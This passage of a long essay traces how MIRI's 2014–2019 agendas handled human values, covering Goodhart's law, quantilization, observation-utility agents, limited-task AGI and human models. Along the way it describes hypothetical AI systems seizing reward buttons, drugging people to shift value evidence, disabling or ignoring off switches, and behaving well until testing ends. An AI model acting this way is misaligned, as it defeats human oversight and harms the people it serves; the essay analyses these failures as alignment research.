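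Demski and Garrabrant argue that giving the system a person's own judgement in place of a crude proxy wouldn't solve this. Nobody could trust a person to evaluate proposals that a powerful search has selected for looking good to that person, so the problem would remain "even if a system's judgments about values perfectly reflect a human's". On this view, even complete success at copying human values, in the sense of copying people's judgements, would leave a problem about optimization.

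Their best available remedy is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor had developed before she led the 2016 agenda, and which belongs to its topic of mild optimization. The designers supply a trusted way of picking plans at random, for which they are confident that the proxy's average error is at most *c*. The system ranks the plans by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction *f*. In the worst case, all of the error sits in that top fraction, so:

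expected overestimate ≤ *c* / *f*

With 1,000 equally likely plans and an average error of 0.02, the errors add up to 20. If the system picks from the best 100 plans, it overestimates by at most 0.2 on average. If it picks from the best 10, the limit rises to 2, which guarantees nothing because quality only runs from 0 to 1. A smaller *f* gives better-looking plans but a weaker guarantee, so designers will be tempted to keep lowering it until something goes wrong, possibly suddenly. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where the trusted distribution would come from. A quantilizer also has no reason to build successors that are quantilizers.

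In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas on rainy days, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. To avoid mistaking correlation for causation, an agent has to work out correctly what would happen if it acted differently, which is the central question of decision theory. So one of the ways a specified value goes wrong can't be fixed without the theory of agents.

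In adversarial Goodhart, another agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. This can happen even to someone building a helper from scratch, because a search through a large enough space of programs or plans is bound to find some that act as adversaries, and these may behave well until testing is over. Manheim, commenting under *Robust Delegation*, no longer considered this a separate way for a measure to fail. He saw the same three failures as in the single-agent case, made worse by competition and coordination problems.

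The four types of Goodhart effect appear roughly in this order as optimization power increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Designers may therefore learn little about the later types by testing a system for the early ones, even if it passes every test.

### Why scoring plans with the present goal removes the temptation

None of this would matter if the system optimised what people want instead of a proxy. Nobody can write down what people want, so Demski and Garrabrant ask whether the system could learn it.

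The obvious way is to reward AIXI, for example with a button that people press whenever it does something they like. But, as with the photograph in front of the camera, AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the button, which is called wireheading. It might behave well throughout training and seize the button afterwards. Putting the button inside the agent, as a box that watches events and issues rewards, doesn't help. Even if the box is intelligent and punishes every attempt to tamper with it, an agent that understands its situation still has a motive to take control of the box.

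Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper contains a different design, the observation-utility maximiser. For each plan, it does the following:

1. It predicts what would happen if it carried out the plan.
2. It runs that prediction through the utility function it has now.
3. It compares the results and carries out the plan that scored highest.

Suppose the function counts acceptable dinners, and the robot is considering three plans. The figures are only for illustration.

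| Plan | Dinners | Reward signal afterwards | Score for a reward maximiser | Score under the present utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook dinner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seize the reward button | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Rewrite the robot's scoring so that it always gives 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The reward maximiser goes for the button. The second kind of agent can predict just as well that tampering would lead to a reading of 1,000, but it isn't trying to get a high reading. It uses its present function to score a future with no dinner, and the score is 0. The last row is the clearest case, because the rewritten scoring would rate that future very highly, but it doesn't exist yet and so plays no part in the decision. Demski and Garrabrant remark that a reinforcement learner keeps working against people's attempts to stop it from wireheading, and that with this change "the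 problem vanishes". In a footnote to the paper version, they compare this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. The agent needs to use its utility function, and the trouble starts when its goal merely refers to one.

The design stops the agent from tampering with its scoring, but it doesn't guarantee that the function scores the right things. If the function looks only at what the camera shows, the agent could still score well by putting a photograph of a dinner in front of the camera.

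### Why it comes back when people are the source

The second step assumes that the agent has the right utility function. An agent that has to learn this function from people is like Dewey's value learner, which averages over candidate functions, weighting each by the evidence. The agent's own actions can change that evidence, so the earlier problem can return.

Demski and Garrabrant's example is a drug that makes people care only about taking it. Suppose the robot can either cook people a decent dinner or give them the drug. If it cooks, their behaviour afterwards will leave it 90% sure that they value dinners, and by that standard the evening is worth 0.8. Ignoring the other candidates for what they value, this plan scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it gives them the drug, their behaviour will leave it 99% sure that they value the drug. It can supply the drug without limit, so by that standard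 the evening is worth 1, and the plan scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The robot therefore gives them the drug.

In the dinner example, the function for evaluating the plan was set before the robot considered any plan. Here the plan affects which function is used to evaluate it. Without altering its own code, the robot has changed the people whose behaviour that code treats as evidence about what is good.

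The designers could tell the robot to ignore anything people do while on the drug. But then they need a rule that separates evidence about people's values from the effects of interfering with them, and Soares had noted that even a question influences the person who answers it.

The robot also has to identify the people in its world-model first. If its object recognition is only good on average, it may mistake for a person something that is far easier to please, which leads back to wireheading.

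Demski and Garrabrant conclude, "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked". In 2018 they left open whether this hacking is one of the four forms of Goodhart's law. The paper version adds that it could be extremal, because the highest-scoring plans tend to involve manipulation, or causal, because interfering with people breaks the link between their behaviour and their values.

The chapter states the need for a stable pointer to value, an idea that MIRI credits to Demski's work in 2017. Such a pointer would refer indirectly to what people value, and an agent following it would gain nothing by altering what it refers to. The chapter does not give a construction that meets this requirement.

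"Embedded Agency" describes two partial ideas. One comes from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who pointed out in 2017 how much depends on where feedback comes from. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns how good a state is only by being in it, so a corrupted state can inflate its own rating. In their decoupled version, the agent can get feedback about one state while in others. Suppose a robot can be in the kitchen, the hall or the cellar, and a faulty meter in the cellar rates the cellar at 100. A standard learner has only that rating. A decoupled learner also gets ratings of the cellar while it is in the kitchen and the hall, and if both are 0, it can discount the 100. This works as long as enough of the sources are sound. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the original, small agent has to be in the feedback loop in the right way, but they doubt that it knows enough to fill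 that role.

The other idea is to make the original agent more capable instead of creating a separate successor. In Paul Christiano's proposal, a large tree of simulated copies of a person splits a hard question into easier ones. The copies already have the person's values, so in principle nobody has to load them. But the copies have to divide the work safely, and one that resorted to a brute-force search for an answer could run into Goodhart's law again.

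The discussion then turns to subsystem alignment, where the problem of pointers also arises. An agent that builds houses may set up a subsystem to build stairs, and it wants stairs that belong in a house. It has to ask for them without giving the subsystem a reason to merely convince it that the stairs are good. Demski and Garrabrant note that this resembles pointing a successor at human values, except that a successor can be large enough to learn everything its predecessor cares about. A subsystem has to be smaller than the whole agent, so it can't represent the agent's whole goal.

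### Did values disappear?

The table shows where the 2018 text places value learning, the four obstacles that Soares and Fallenstein listed in 2014, and two closely related topics from elsewhere in the agenda.

| Problem in 2014 | Heading in 2014 | Place in "Embedded Agency" |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Values | Robust delegation, as one of its three major open problems |
| Multi-level world-models | Values | Embedded world-models, as a major open problem |
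| Ambiguity identification | Values | No place in the chapter on delegation or in the lists of open problems; the nearest thing is the worry about realizability |
| Operator modelling | Values | Not named; parts of it appear in the toddler game, in the problem of finding humans in the world, and in human manipulation |
| Normative uncertainty | Values | No place of its own; the nearest thing is the remark that people don't know what they want |
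| Ontology identification | Agent design | Embedded world-models, as "ontological crises" |
| Corrigibility | Error tolerance | Robust delegation, as a major open problem |

Values therefore remained part of the agenda. The general problem got a prominent place, one labelled problem moved to another category, and a third is still covered, though not by name. The reading list that accompanies Demski and Garrabrant's text likewise puts Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* and Dewey's paper under robust delegation, and de Blanc's paper on ontological crises under world-models. The old heading also survives as a phrase in the chapter on subsystem alignment, where Demski and Garrabrant write that trouble would remain "even if we get value specification exactly right", because a system in use meets situations that its training didn't contain.

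The robust delegation chapter also keeps only part of the 2016 agenda. It lists informed oversight as an example of robust delegation, covers mild optimization in the form of quantilization, and recasts the sandwich problem as a question about pointers. It omits conservative concepts, which Taylor and colleagues had linked closely to ambiguity identification.

In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the introductory post, Garrabrant called embedded agency "basically a refactoring" of agent foundations. Programmers use the word for reorganising code without changing what it does. He said these were "mostly all the same problems", which MIRI had previously presented as things it wished it understood about aligning AI and now presented as parts of one central mystery about how agents in the world can work at all. He added that the two lists overlapped because both came from people looking for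 what was still mysterious about AI.

The remark is fair for the agenda as a whole. Of the fifteen problems that Soares and Fallenstein had labelled, eight were about agent design, and the 2018 text is largely about those subjects. But only four were about values, so "mostly the same" could be true even if all four had been dropped. Two of those four have no clear successor, so "refactoring" is too generous a word for what happened to the value problems, because refactoring code is supposed to preserve everything it does.

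Normative uncertainty has no natural place in a theory about an initial agent and its successor, because the initial agent's goals are the standard in such a theory, however confused they are, and the problem is how to pass them on. The theory doesn't cover whether those goals are good, or whose goals should count when the "initial agent" is really several billion people. But ambiguity identification would have fitted in easily, as the study of a successor that notices when its instructions don't settle a case and asks its predecessor. Its absence probably has more to do with the state of the research, since Taylor, who had done most of the work on it, had left with doubts about her approach.

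The new presentation also changed the criteria for including a problem. In the same comment, Garrabrant compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Other researchers start from a plan for a safe system and look for flaws in it, whereas he wanted to build up understanding until the problem looked easier. He borrowed an illustration from Evan Hubinger, who had tried to solve a puzzle about robots in a maze by proposing solutions and looking for counterexamples. Garrabrant would instead prove everything he could about the robots until one of the results turned out to be the answer, though he didn't think the story quite captured his approach. Demski and Garrabrant likewise write that in most cases they are not trying to connect their research problems directly to particular failures of AI systems.

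A plan for a safe system, like the 2014 agenda, is incomplete unless it includes the choice of goal, but a list of mysteries about agency can leave that out without having a gap. When a reader asked Garrabrant what the other major parts of the alignment problem were, besides embedded agency, he replied that he was trying to figure that out.

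## 2014 to 2019: the reasons for treating values as separable

An agenda, two talks, a fundraising post, a strategy update and an essay on modelling people explain why MIRI's researchers worked on agents before values. The researchers seldom offered these explanations as reasons for dropping the separate heading for values. Most were arguments for related choices, such as studying agent design or starting with modest goals, and the reader has to infer the conclusion about values. The four most common arguments fit together less well than one might expect.

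### A broom and a cauldron

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Yudkowsky used the scene in a talk at Stanford in May 2016, and MIRI published an abridged version of the talk in *AI Alignment*. Soares used the same scene in a 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI also published.

Suppose the broom is a robot whose utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Its expected utility is then the probability that the cauldron is full. The figures below are illustrative and assume that a flood is ten times as bad for Mickey as a full cauldron is good.

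| Plan | Chance that the cauldron is full | Robot's score | Mickey's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill it once and stop | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Keep pouring | 99.99% | 0.9999 | about −9 |
| Build more brooms and keep pouring | 99.999% | 0.99999 | about −9 |

The goal of filling one cauldron has two faults. It omits almost everything else Mickey cares about, such as keeping the floor dry. It also gives the robot no reason to stop, because a robot that maximises its chance of success can always try to become slightly surer that the cauldron is full.

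An off switch doesn't help much. A robot that understands the switch will predict a lower score if someone uses it, so it has a reason to get in the way. MIRI's researchers tried adding a second utility function, for being safely suspended, that takes over when someone presses a button. To stop the robot from caring whether anyone presses it, they added a constant θ to the second function:

θ = (best expected score for filling) − (best expected score for suspending)

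If the best plan for filling scores 0.999 and the best plan for suspending scores 0.95, θ is 0.049, and the robot can expect 0.999 either way. But a robot that gains nothing from the button has no reason to keep it working. It acts as though nobody will ever press the button, so it will readily delete the button's code or build helpers that ignore it. This was still an open problem in both talks.

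Soares's argument in the Google talk goes roughly as follows.

1. Nobody knows how to write a program that would safely put one strawberry on a plate, or make as much diamond as possible, even for an arbitrarily large computer.
2. As long as that is true, developers with good intentions and developers with bad ones will produce equally bad outcomes.
3. So researchers should first learn how to point a system at some goal, and questions about which goal, or whose, can wait.

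Soares stated the first two steps himself. He stated the third only about two particular questions, whether the wrong people might build the first such system and how to "solve" all of morality in advance. Yudkowsky (2016) had made a similar point the year before, in the abstract of his talk *The AI Alignment Problem*. He supposed that someone could formally specify an agent's preferences, and asked whether they could then get it to move a strawberry safely. Neither of them concluded that value specification didn't need its own heading. That conclusion is an inference, though MIRI's later language supports it. MIRI (2019) said in that year's fundraiser that it wanted to learn to "aim" AI systems "at known goals", which takes the goals as given.

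Both speakers defended the first step with a comparison to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. A machine didn't beat the world champion for another 47 years, but from 1950 people knew what they were trying to approximate. Soares thought alignment was still at the stage before Shannon. With unlimited computing power he could write a program, similar to AIXI, that strongly optimised the future, but he couldn't choose the direction.

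Soares's two examples, however, support different conclusions. The diamond goal involves no human values, so if nobody can build a diamond maximiser, something other than values must be missing. But he wanted the strawberry on the plate without catastrophic side effects, and what counts as a catastrophe depends on what people care about. The first fault in the broom's goal also involves human values, because its utility function leaves one out. The 2014 agenda called this a problem of value specification.

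Soares included value learning in the work on aiming. In the same talk he said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure that the system's search for actions serves the goal it has learned. He considered the second the most neglected, tractable and important. His argument is a good reason to postpone the question of what humanity should want, but not the question of how a machine acquires a goal from people, which made up most of the 2014 section on values.

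The second step is also too strong. It holds if developers can't aim at all, but they may be able to aim roughly. The choice of target then matters, because some targets leave more room for error than others.

A year later Soares was less sure of the terms of his own argument. In its 2018 strategy update, MIRI described its purpose as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares gave "optimization" and "aiming" as examples of ideas he couldn't yet explain without that risk. This fits his view that the theory had to come first, but it also means that nobody could say exactly what the skill of aiming consisted of, or whether it included knowing something about human values.

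### Four tests for choosing a topic

Soares and Fallenstein made a more practical argument in the 2014 agenda. They wanted topics that people couldn't safely leave to machines, that offered concrete problems to start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with aligned systems in particular. These criteria favoured agent design, where they saw the most questions to work on.

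They chose all six topics by these tests, so they must have thought value learning passed. They didn't go through the tests one by one for each topic, so the verdicts below are inferences from what they and others wrote.

| Test | What it requires | How value learning does |
|---|---|---|
| Not delegable | Leaving the research to machines would be unsafe | Passes for giving a system the right motives, less clearly for finding out what people want |
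| Tractable | People can make progress immediately | Passes for ambiguity identification, fails for normative uncertainty |
| Uncrowded | Few people work on it, and ordinary AI research may not solve it | Passes in 2014, less clearly by 2017 |
| Focused | It helps with aligned systems more than with AI in general | Passes, more easily than agent design |

One of Soares and Fallenstein's tests was whether research could be delegated to machines. They were willing to delegate computer vision and language processing, since a capable system has an incentive to improve at them, but they would not delegate corrigibility research to a system that might have an incentive to deceive its makers.

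Value learning falls on both sides of this line. Any system that deals with people has a reason to learn what they want, but Soares explained in a footnote to the Google talk why it has no similar reason to correct its own values. A cooking robot with a false belief about the oven will spoil dinners, which lowers its score, so it will try to find the mistake. A robot that has learned to value empty plates will throw the food away and score itself highly for doing so. Its makers have to get the values right, or keep the ability to change them, because the robot won't notice that anything is wrong. Mistaken values also need not make a system less effective, as mistaken beliefs tend to do. By this test, the central part of value learning should rank very high.

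Soares and Fallenstein considered whether people could build a system that makes good enough decisions, confine it to safe subjects, and let it work out a better decision theory by asking what humans would have wanted. They argued that people didn't know enough even for this indirect approach, and that delegating a task before understanding it is risky. For example, it would be hard to ask a machine for good ways to update probabilities before anyone understood Bayesian reasoning. The same argument applies to values. A machine can't safely look for "what people want" until someone has decided what counts as wanting, and the agenda left much of that question to philosophers.

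The results on tractability were mixed from the start, and they looked worse after MIRI later judged the problems of the 2016 agenda "less obviously tractable". The tractability test also favours problems that are easy to state over problems that matter more. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this because they thought the hardest work couldn't begin until someone had designs for smarter-than-human systems.

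The third test gave MIRI a reason to leave values to other researchers as they took up the subject. By 2017, researchers at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley were publishing on value specification and corrigibility, and Russell had made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work. Almost nobody outside MIRI was working on its version of agent design. The 2014 agenda had set a precedent. It describes program verification, the mathematical checking of software, as "absolutely crucial" but omits it because a lively community was already studying it. A topic's absence from MIRI's list therefore did not mean that MIRI thought it unimportant. MIRI may plausibly have reasoned the same way about values, but this is a guess.

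Agent design was the part that needed defending on the last test. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that some readers thought their agenda sounded like general AI theory, and that progress on it could make intelligent systems easier to build. They answered that progress would also make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, and again used chess as their example. A programmer who knows what perfect chess play would be can judge how well a shortcut approximates it. A critic could accept this argument and still ask whether real AI systems would ever approximate MIRI's theories.

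### Dewey's doubts and Soares's reply

Daniel Dewey asked this question in 2017. His 2011 paper had proposed the value learner, and he now led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy's staff had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for agent design that MIRI would recognise as its own. They fell back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
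2. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide, its designers will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. So the designers need that account first.

Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes could be catastrophic, but he doubted MIRI's research would provide an account that anyone could apply. He had found no case of researchers using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design or repair an AI system. AIXI was the closest thing to such a theory, and he could report only that two accomplished machine-learning researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. He also thought a promising theory would have won more supporters among AI researchers by then, as MIRI's work on value specification and corrigibility had.

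He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory of agent design would significantly help if researchers did relatively little other work on alignment. After accounting for that other work, his estimate was about 10%.

Dewey's critique is relevant to values because of the alternative he favoured, which was to train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed. People would approve methods of reasoning, rules of thumb for cases that no theory covers, and judgements about which outcomes are desirable. The system would learn how to think and what to value together, from the same source, so it could learn values before anyone had a theory of agents.

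Dewey also borrowed an argument from Paul Christiano about how precisely developers need to specify human preferences. Christiano thought that even a system with a vague understanding of people would know that they don't want to be killed or manipulated, and that they would like it to ask when it is unsure. A system that starts anywhere near the right interpretation of human preferences will therefore behave in ways that lead it closer. He compared the right interpretation to a point inside a "massive crater" of interpretations that are good enough. If he is right, human preferences are easier to specify adequately than they look, and the precision developers need depends on the goal they choose.

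Soares replied that Dewey's summary was decent, but he changed the third step. He worried that design choices that look small early on could make the finished system extremely difficult to align, not that every minor bug would cause a catastrophe. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. He thought the most likely failures were that a project would never get its system to work, or would see that the system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. Methods for directing a system's work at the right problem would be especially hard to improvise at that stage.

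This argument is better than the one it replaced because it doesn't require tiny errors to be fatal. Soares gave a reason to start on basic questions early, but less of a reason to choose some of them over others. Value learning raises several basic questions too. How a system gets its goals is also an early design choice, and a bad one could be just as hard to reverse.

Dewey's percentages were personal estimates, and he warned that parts of his assessment would probably turn out to be wrong. He still thought the work was so neglected that even a 10% chance justified some support, and that MIRI was about the right size for it.

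The disagreement was partly about what the argument for agent design was, and this was still unclear five years later. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four versions and notes that supporters had sometimes used more than one, or left it ambiguous which they meant. The most modest is that the research will produce something useful along the way. The second is that nobody can align an AI system without becoming less confused about agency. The third and fourth are more specific forms of the second. The third is that the theory has to be precise enough to build at least one agent that people understand. The fourth is that it has to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one produced by an opaque training process.

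Whether a theory is meant for building agents or has to cover any agent matters for whether values are separable, though Rice and Manheim don't discuss this. People who build an agent from a theory can leave a place in the design for the goal and fill it in later. A theory that has to cover any agent must also cover those with no such place. If nobody ever wrote the goal down, people applying the theory also have to find out what the system is pursuing.

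### A limited task first, humanity's values later

The third argument is that the value problem can be made smaller, not that it can be skipped. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (March 2016), Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in task-directed AI. The companion article, Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, gives several reasons why such a system might be safer than an autonomous sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during the task, it needs only enough power for the job, and its makers don't have to specify human values completely. Building this kind of system instead might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

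In its 2017 fundraising post, MIRI built a strategy around this idea. It started from the outcome it wanted and worked backward, asking how each step was most likely to come about.

1. In the long run, humanity works out what the best future would be and creates it. Nobody can yet say much about such a future with confidence, and anyone who rushed to fix one in place would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
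2. To get this right, humanity needs a stable period in which people can improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem for autonomous systems.
3. Before that, somebody has to end the acute risk period, in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades.
4. Ending it requires some new technology.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is for task-directed AGI to carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
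6. For this, developers need an aligned AGI with no more capabilities than the tasks require.
7. To build one, they need a well-run project that is ahead of its rivals, and a detailed understanding of what each part of their system is doing.
8. Such understanding is possible only if leading developers steer early towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align.

MIRI's plan lists its steps in reverse order, with MIRI's own research at step 8. Working out what humanity should want is step 1, and machines that act on a full answer come at step 2. Both follow the first AGI, so under this plan its builders don't need a theory of human values.

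MIRI assumed a good outcome and asked how it would most probably have happened. The resulting chain of eight steps looks fragile, and MIRI didn't claim that the whole sequence was likely. To reject the plan, a critic would have to show that another route was more likely, and MIRI agreed that some other routes were worth funding.

The post also contains Garrabrant's four categories, but MIRI didn't connect them with the strategy. The 2018 update comes closest to an explicit exclusion. MIRI hoped that its new research might eventually open the way to "the entire list of basic alignment issues". According to a footnote, the list covers what developers need for limited tasks, not everything they would need for an autonomous system acting on something like coherent extrapolated volition.

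The footnote refers to a distinction Christiano set out in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious value learner learns what a person wants over the very long term. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, such a learner could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. A narrow value learner learns the smaller goals a person is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It might correct mistakes the person would recognise as mistakes, but it wouldn't replace the person's plans with very different ones.

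Christiano thought the ambitious version was hard because people's answers about large questions are uncertain and inconsistent, and there may often be no single thing they want. It also has to cover situations unlike any people have faced. *What is narrow value learning?*, a later article on the same distinction, adds that people haven't yet developed standards for judging such situations, which leaves no standards for a system to learn.

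MIRI concluded from this that limited systems should come first and autonomous ones later. Christiano suspected that narrow value learning might be enough even for very capable autonomous systems, a view MIRI acknowledges in a footnote. One of his reasons was that some of people's smaller goals are very general, such as keeping effective control of their machines, gaining resources, and better understanding what they want. A system that learned these goals well could use all its abilities to pursue them while leaving people in control of the results. Narrow value learning might also correct people's errors while they think through the larger questions, which would bring them closer to an ambitious answer without anyone having to write one down.

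### How much of human values does a limited task need?

A user who asks for a limited task usually also means "and don't do anything drastic", but it is hard to specify what counts as drastic. Soares and Fallenstein had already written in 2014 that it is implausible to specify an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, "even for simple tasks".

One hope was to define "drastic" without mentioning values, by measuring how much the system changes the world. Yudkowsky went through some attempts in his Stanford talk. One was to take points from the robot for every part of its world-model that its actions disturb. This works until the robot learns about gravity and realises that moving a hand also moves the Moon, very slightly. Every action then disturbs everything and gets the same penalty. A better measure might add up how far everything ends up from where it would have been if the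 robot had done nothing. But a robot that cured a patient's cancer could lower its penalty by making sure the patient died anyway, so that the death statistics stayed the same.

The second failure makes values relevant again. The patient's survival is a large effect of the cure and also its purpose. A measure that counts only the size of changes can't distinguish the effects people want from those they would object to.

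In comments under Arbital's article on task-directed AGI, Christiano doubted that a machine could follow an instruction such as "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call a harm. If it can do that, he argued, it can also predict what instructions the user would give, so it could mostly act on those predictions and consult a person only occasionally. He argued that a system that had to consult people about every larger decision would be at an enormous disadvantage, because their advice might itself depend on other AI systems that need to consult people.

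Yudkowsky thought that predicting people's full judgement would be much harder than avoiding unnecessary effects and reporting any large ones for approval. A robot taking the second approach could make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-term effects of robots making burritos. Christiano replied that prediction errors would mostly be harmless, because a machine that predicts its user's instructions isn't going to predict an order to kill the user. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano hadn't yet described a design in which only a wrong prediction could get anyone killed, and that such a design would in principle solve the whole problem.

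Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had a working design, so their exchange doesn't settle how much work on values a limited task requires, but they agreed that it requires some. Yudkowsky thought the machine needs a usable idea of an unnecessary effect and people who can judge its reports. Christiano thought it needs a good model of its users. The limited-task argument therefore supports doing less work on values before the first AGI, but not skipping it entirely.

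The tasks may be far from modest. A technology that ends the acute risk period has to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AGI, and few effects on the world would be larger. A machine designed to avoid large effects would have to allow this one and still recognise the others as effects to avoid.

The limited-task plan also depends on ambiguity identification, a problem that MIRI's 2018 list omits. One advantage of a limited system is that it can ask its users about an unclear case, but as Arbital's article notes, this works only if the system has identified the case as unclear. The plan therefore helps to explain why normative uncertainty dropped out by 2018, but it makes the omission of ambiguity identification harder to justify.

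Yudkowsky had warned that people who started with limited tasks might cross problems off too early. He advised people to think about sovereigns first, list every difficulty, and only then check whether limited tasks made each one easier.

The limited-task argument is also in tension with the argument about aiming. If nearly all of the difficulty is in getting a machine to pursue any goal at all, a limited goal should be nearly as hard as an unlimited one. Yudkowsky recognized this. He thought a sovereign would more likely than not be much harder to build, but he gave some probability to the case in which it would add only about 1% to the difficulty and limiting the task would help very little. To the extent that limiting the task helps, the choice of goal matters from the start.

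A system that follows orders also has a political drawback. Whoever gives the orders can be tempted to use it for their own ends for as long as it runs, whereas the makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly while they are building it. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) restates the case for machines that do what their users mean. The main attraction of this approach is that nobody has to solve ethics before launching such a machine, but the paper acknowledges that it worsens power struggles among the people in control. The question of whose goals should count, which MIRI had put off until the stable period, would come up as soon as the first system started taking orders.

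### Leaving people out of the model

In the other arguments, human values are something a machine will eventually need. In the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar, a DeepMind researcher who was also a MIRI research associate, argued that it might be safer for the first advanced systems to know as little about people as possible. MIRI reported the essay in its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019), and in its fundraiser that December called the role of human models in alignment plans one of the most important issues for research groups to deal with.

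Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean anything in a system that represents what people want, approve of or would do, such as a network that predicts whether a person would say yes to a proposal. They distinguish this from people's actual preferences, which are what people would want on reflection. Their main argument is that people can judge a system's work only by how it looks to them, and a system that models their judgement can produce work that looks good without being good. So when such a system's work looks good, this is weaker evidence that it is good than it would be for a system without a human model.

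Their example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. Before building anything, the engineers run the system on invented cities and inspect its proposals. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it could produce 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good and look good.

| System | Bad designs that look good | Chance that a good-looking design is good |
|---|---|---|
| Models transport only | 45 of 900 | 100 in 145, or 69% |
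| Also models what people approve of | 720 of 900 | 100 in 820, or 12% |

The engineers carry out the same inspection in both cases, but they learn much less from it in the second. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old exams instead of the subject. They say the inspection loses the independence of an audit.

Leaving people out doesn't completely restore this independence. If the engineers reject bad designs and adjust the system each time, they will gradually select for systems whose mistakes they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was weaker, because it acts only when people intervene and not throughout the system's own search. The example is also imperfect, because a system that designs well for human passengers must have some information about what they want.

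Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a goal, the system will pursue the opposite of what its makers wanted. This would probably do less harm if the goal were about solving puzzles than if it were a detailed account of human welfare. A system that represents people well can also manipulate them more easily, and other actors could threaten what it values in order to control it. Finally, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might behave like an agent with its own goals, though they thought human modelling made such an agent only slightly more likely.

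Garrabrant later said he thought his real reason was that safe reasoning about people is very hard to distinguish from dangerous reasoning, since honest explanation can gradually become manipulation. It seemed easier to build a system that thinks only about a topic such as better transistors, and to notice if it started thinking about anything else. This is a version of the limited-task plan, because the system would need to be useful enough to get humanity through the dangerous period.

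This is the strongest form of separation in MIRI's writings of the period, because it would keep values out of the machine altogether. It can't by itself explain decisions MIRI made before 2019, but the idea wasn't new. Arbital's article on task-directed AGI already lists a "behaviorist genie", a system that understands matter very well but barely models minds. The argument also conflicts with the categories Garrabrant drew up in 2017. In those categories, value learning was a central problem of robust delegation, but Kumar and Garrabrant name it among the approaches that have human modelling built in.

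They list many difficulties with avoiding human models. It isn't clear how to make a system useful if it knows nothing about people, since someone still has to turn human wishes into problems that don't mention humans. Even a puzzle contains some information about the people who set it. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many jobs well, so developers who avoid it could fall behind. Impact measures can be defined without a human model, but they make most sense for systems that act in the real world, which will probably need one.

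Despite these problems, Kumar and Garrabrant asked for more practical work on safety without human models, alongside the work that uses them. They noted that MIRI's agent foundations research avoided human models but was theoretical. They also thought that designers should decide early whether to use human models, because a system trained in an artificial world would be much less likely to develop one than a system trained on text and video made by people. Large language models learn from that kind of text, so the argument has little direct application to them, though it may still apply to systems built another way.

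Garrabrant admitted that he had no good alternative. The closest he came to a plan was to use an AI that knew nothing about people to turn Jupiter into a computer, and then run something safe on it. He called this unrealistic, and it would not solve the value problem, since somebody would still have to know what to run.

### Research that MIRI didn't publish

In the 2018 update, MIRI also announced that it would share less of its research by default. It had begun a new programme, based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, in which engineers built software to test theoretical ideas. One aim was to find a new basis for optimization that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to the gradual adjustment by which developers train neural networks. MIRI wrote that it wouldn't share the technical details any time soon. A year later it confirmed that most of its work wasn't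 public.

The policy limits what outsiders can say about MIRI's research after 2018, but it doesn't affect what happened to the headings between 2014 and 2018, because MIRI published the documents that changed them. A lack of public work on value learning after 2018 may mean that MIRI did none or published none. For example, Soares mentioned in the update that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which would count as significant progress in agent foundations. He expected a paper to appear "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

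MIRI's disclosures about its private work suggest that it wasn't mainly about values. Soares described it as tackling the same sort of problem as agent foundations from new angles, and the footnote about limited tasks refers to this programme. This evidence is thin, since both statements are brief and come from the people running the programme.

MIRI's secrecy also makes the case for separating values harder to test. The most convincing evidence would be a theory of agents, developed without reference to human values, that then made it easier to give a system a goal. In 2018 Soares wrote that, for the moment, outsiders would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments rather than demonstrations. In the 2019 fundraiser he reported that progress had been slower than he expected and that he had spent more time than he had hoped clearing up his own confusion.

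## 2017 to 2022: results that tie values back to the theory of agents

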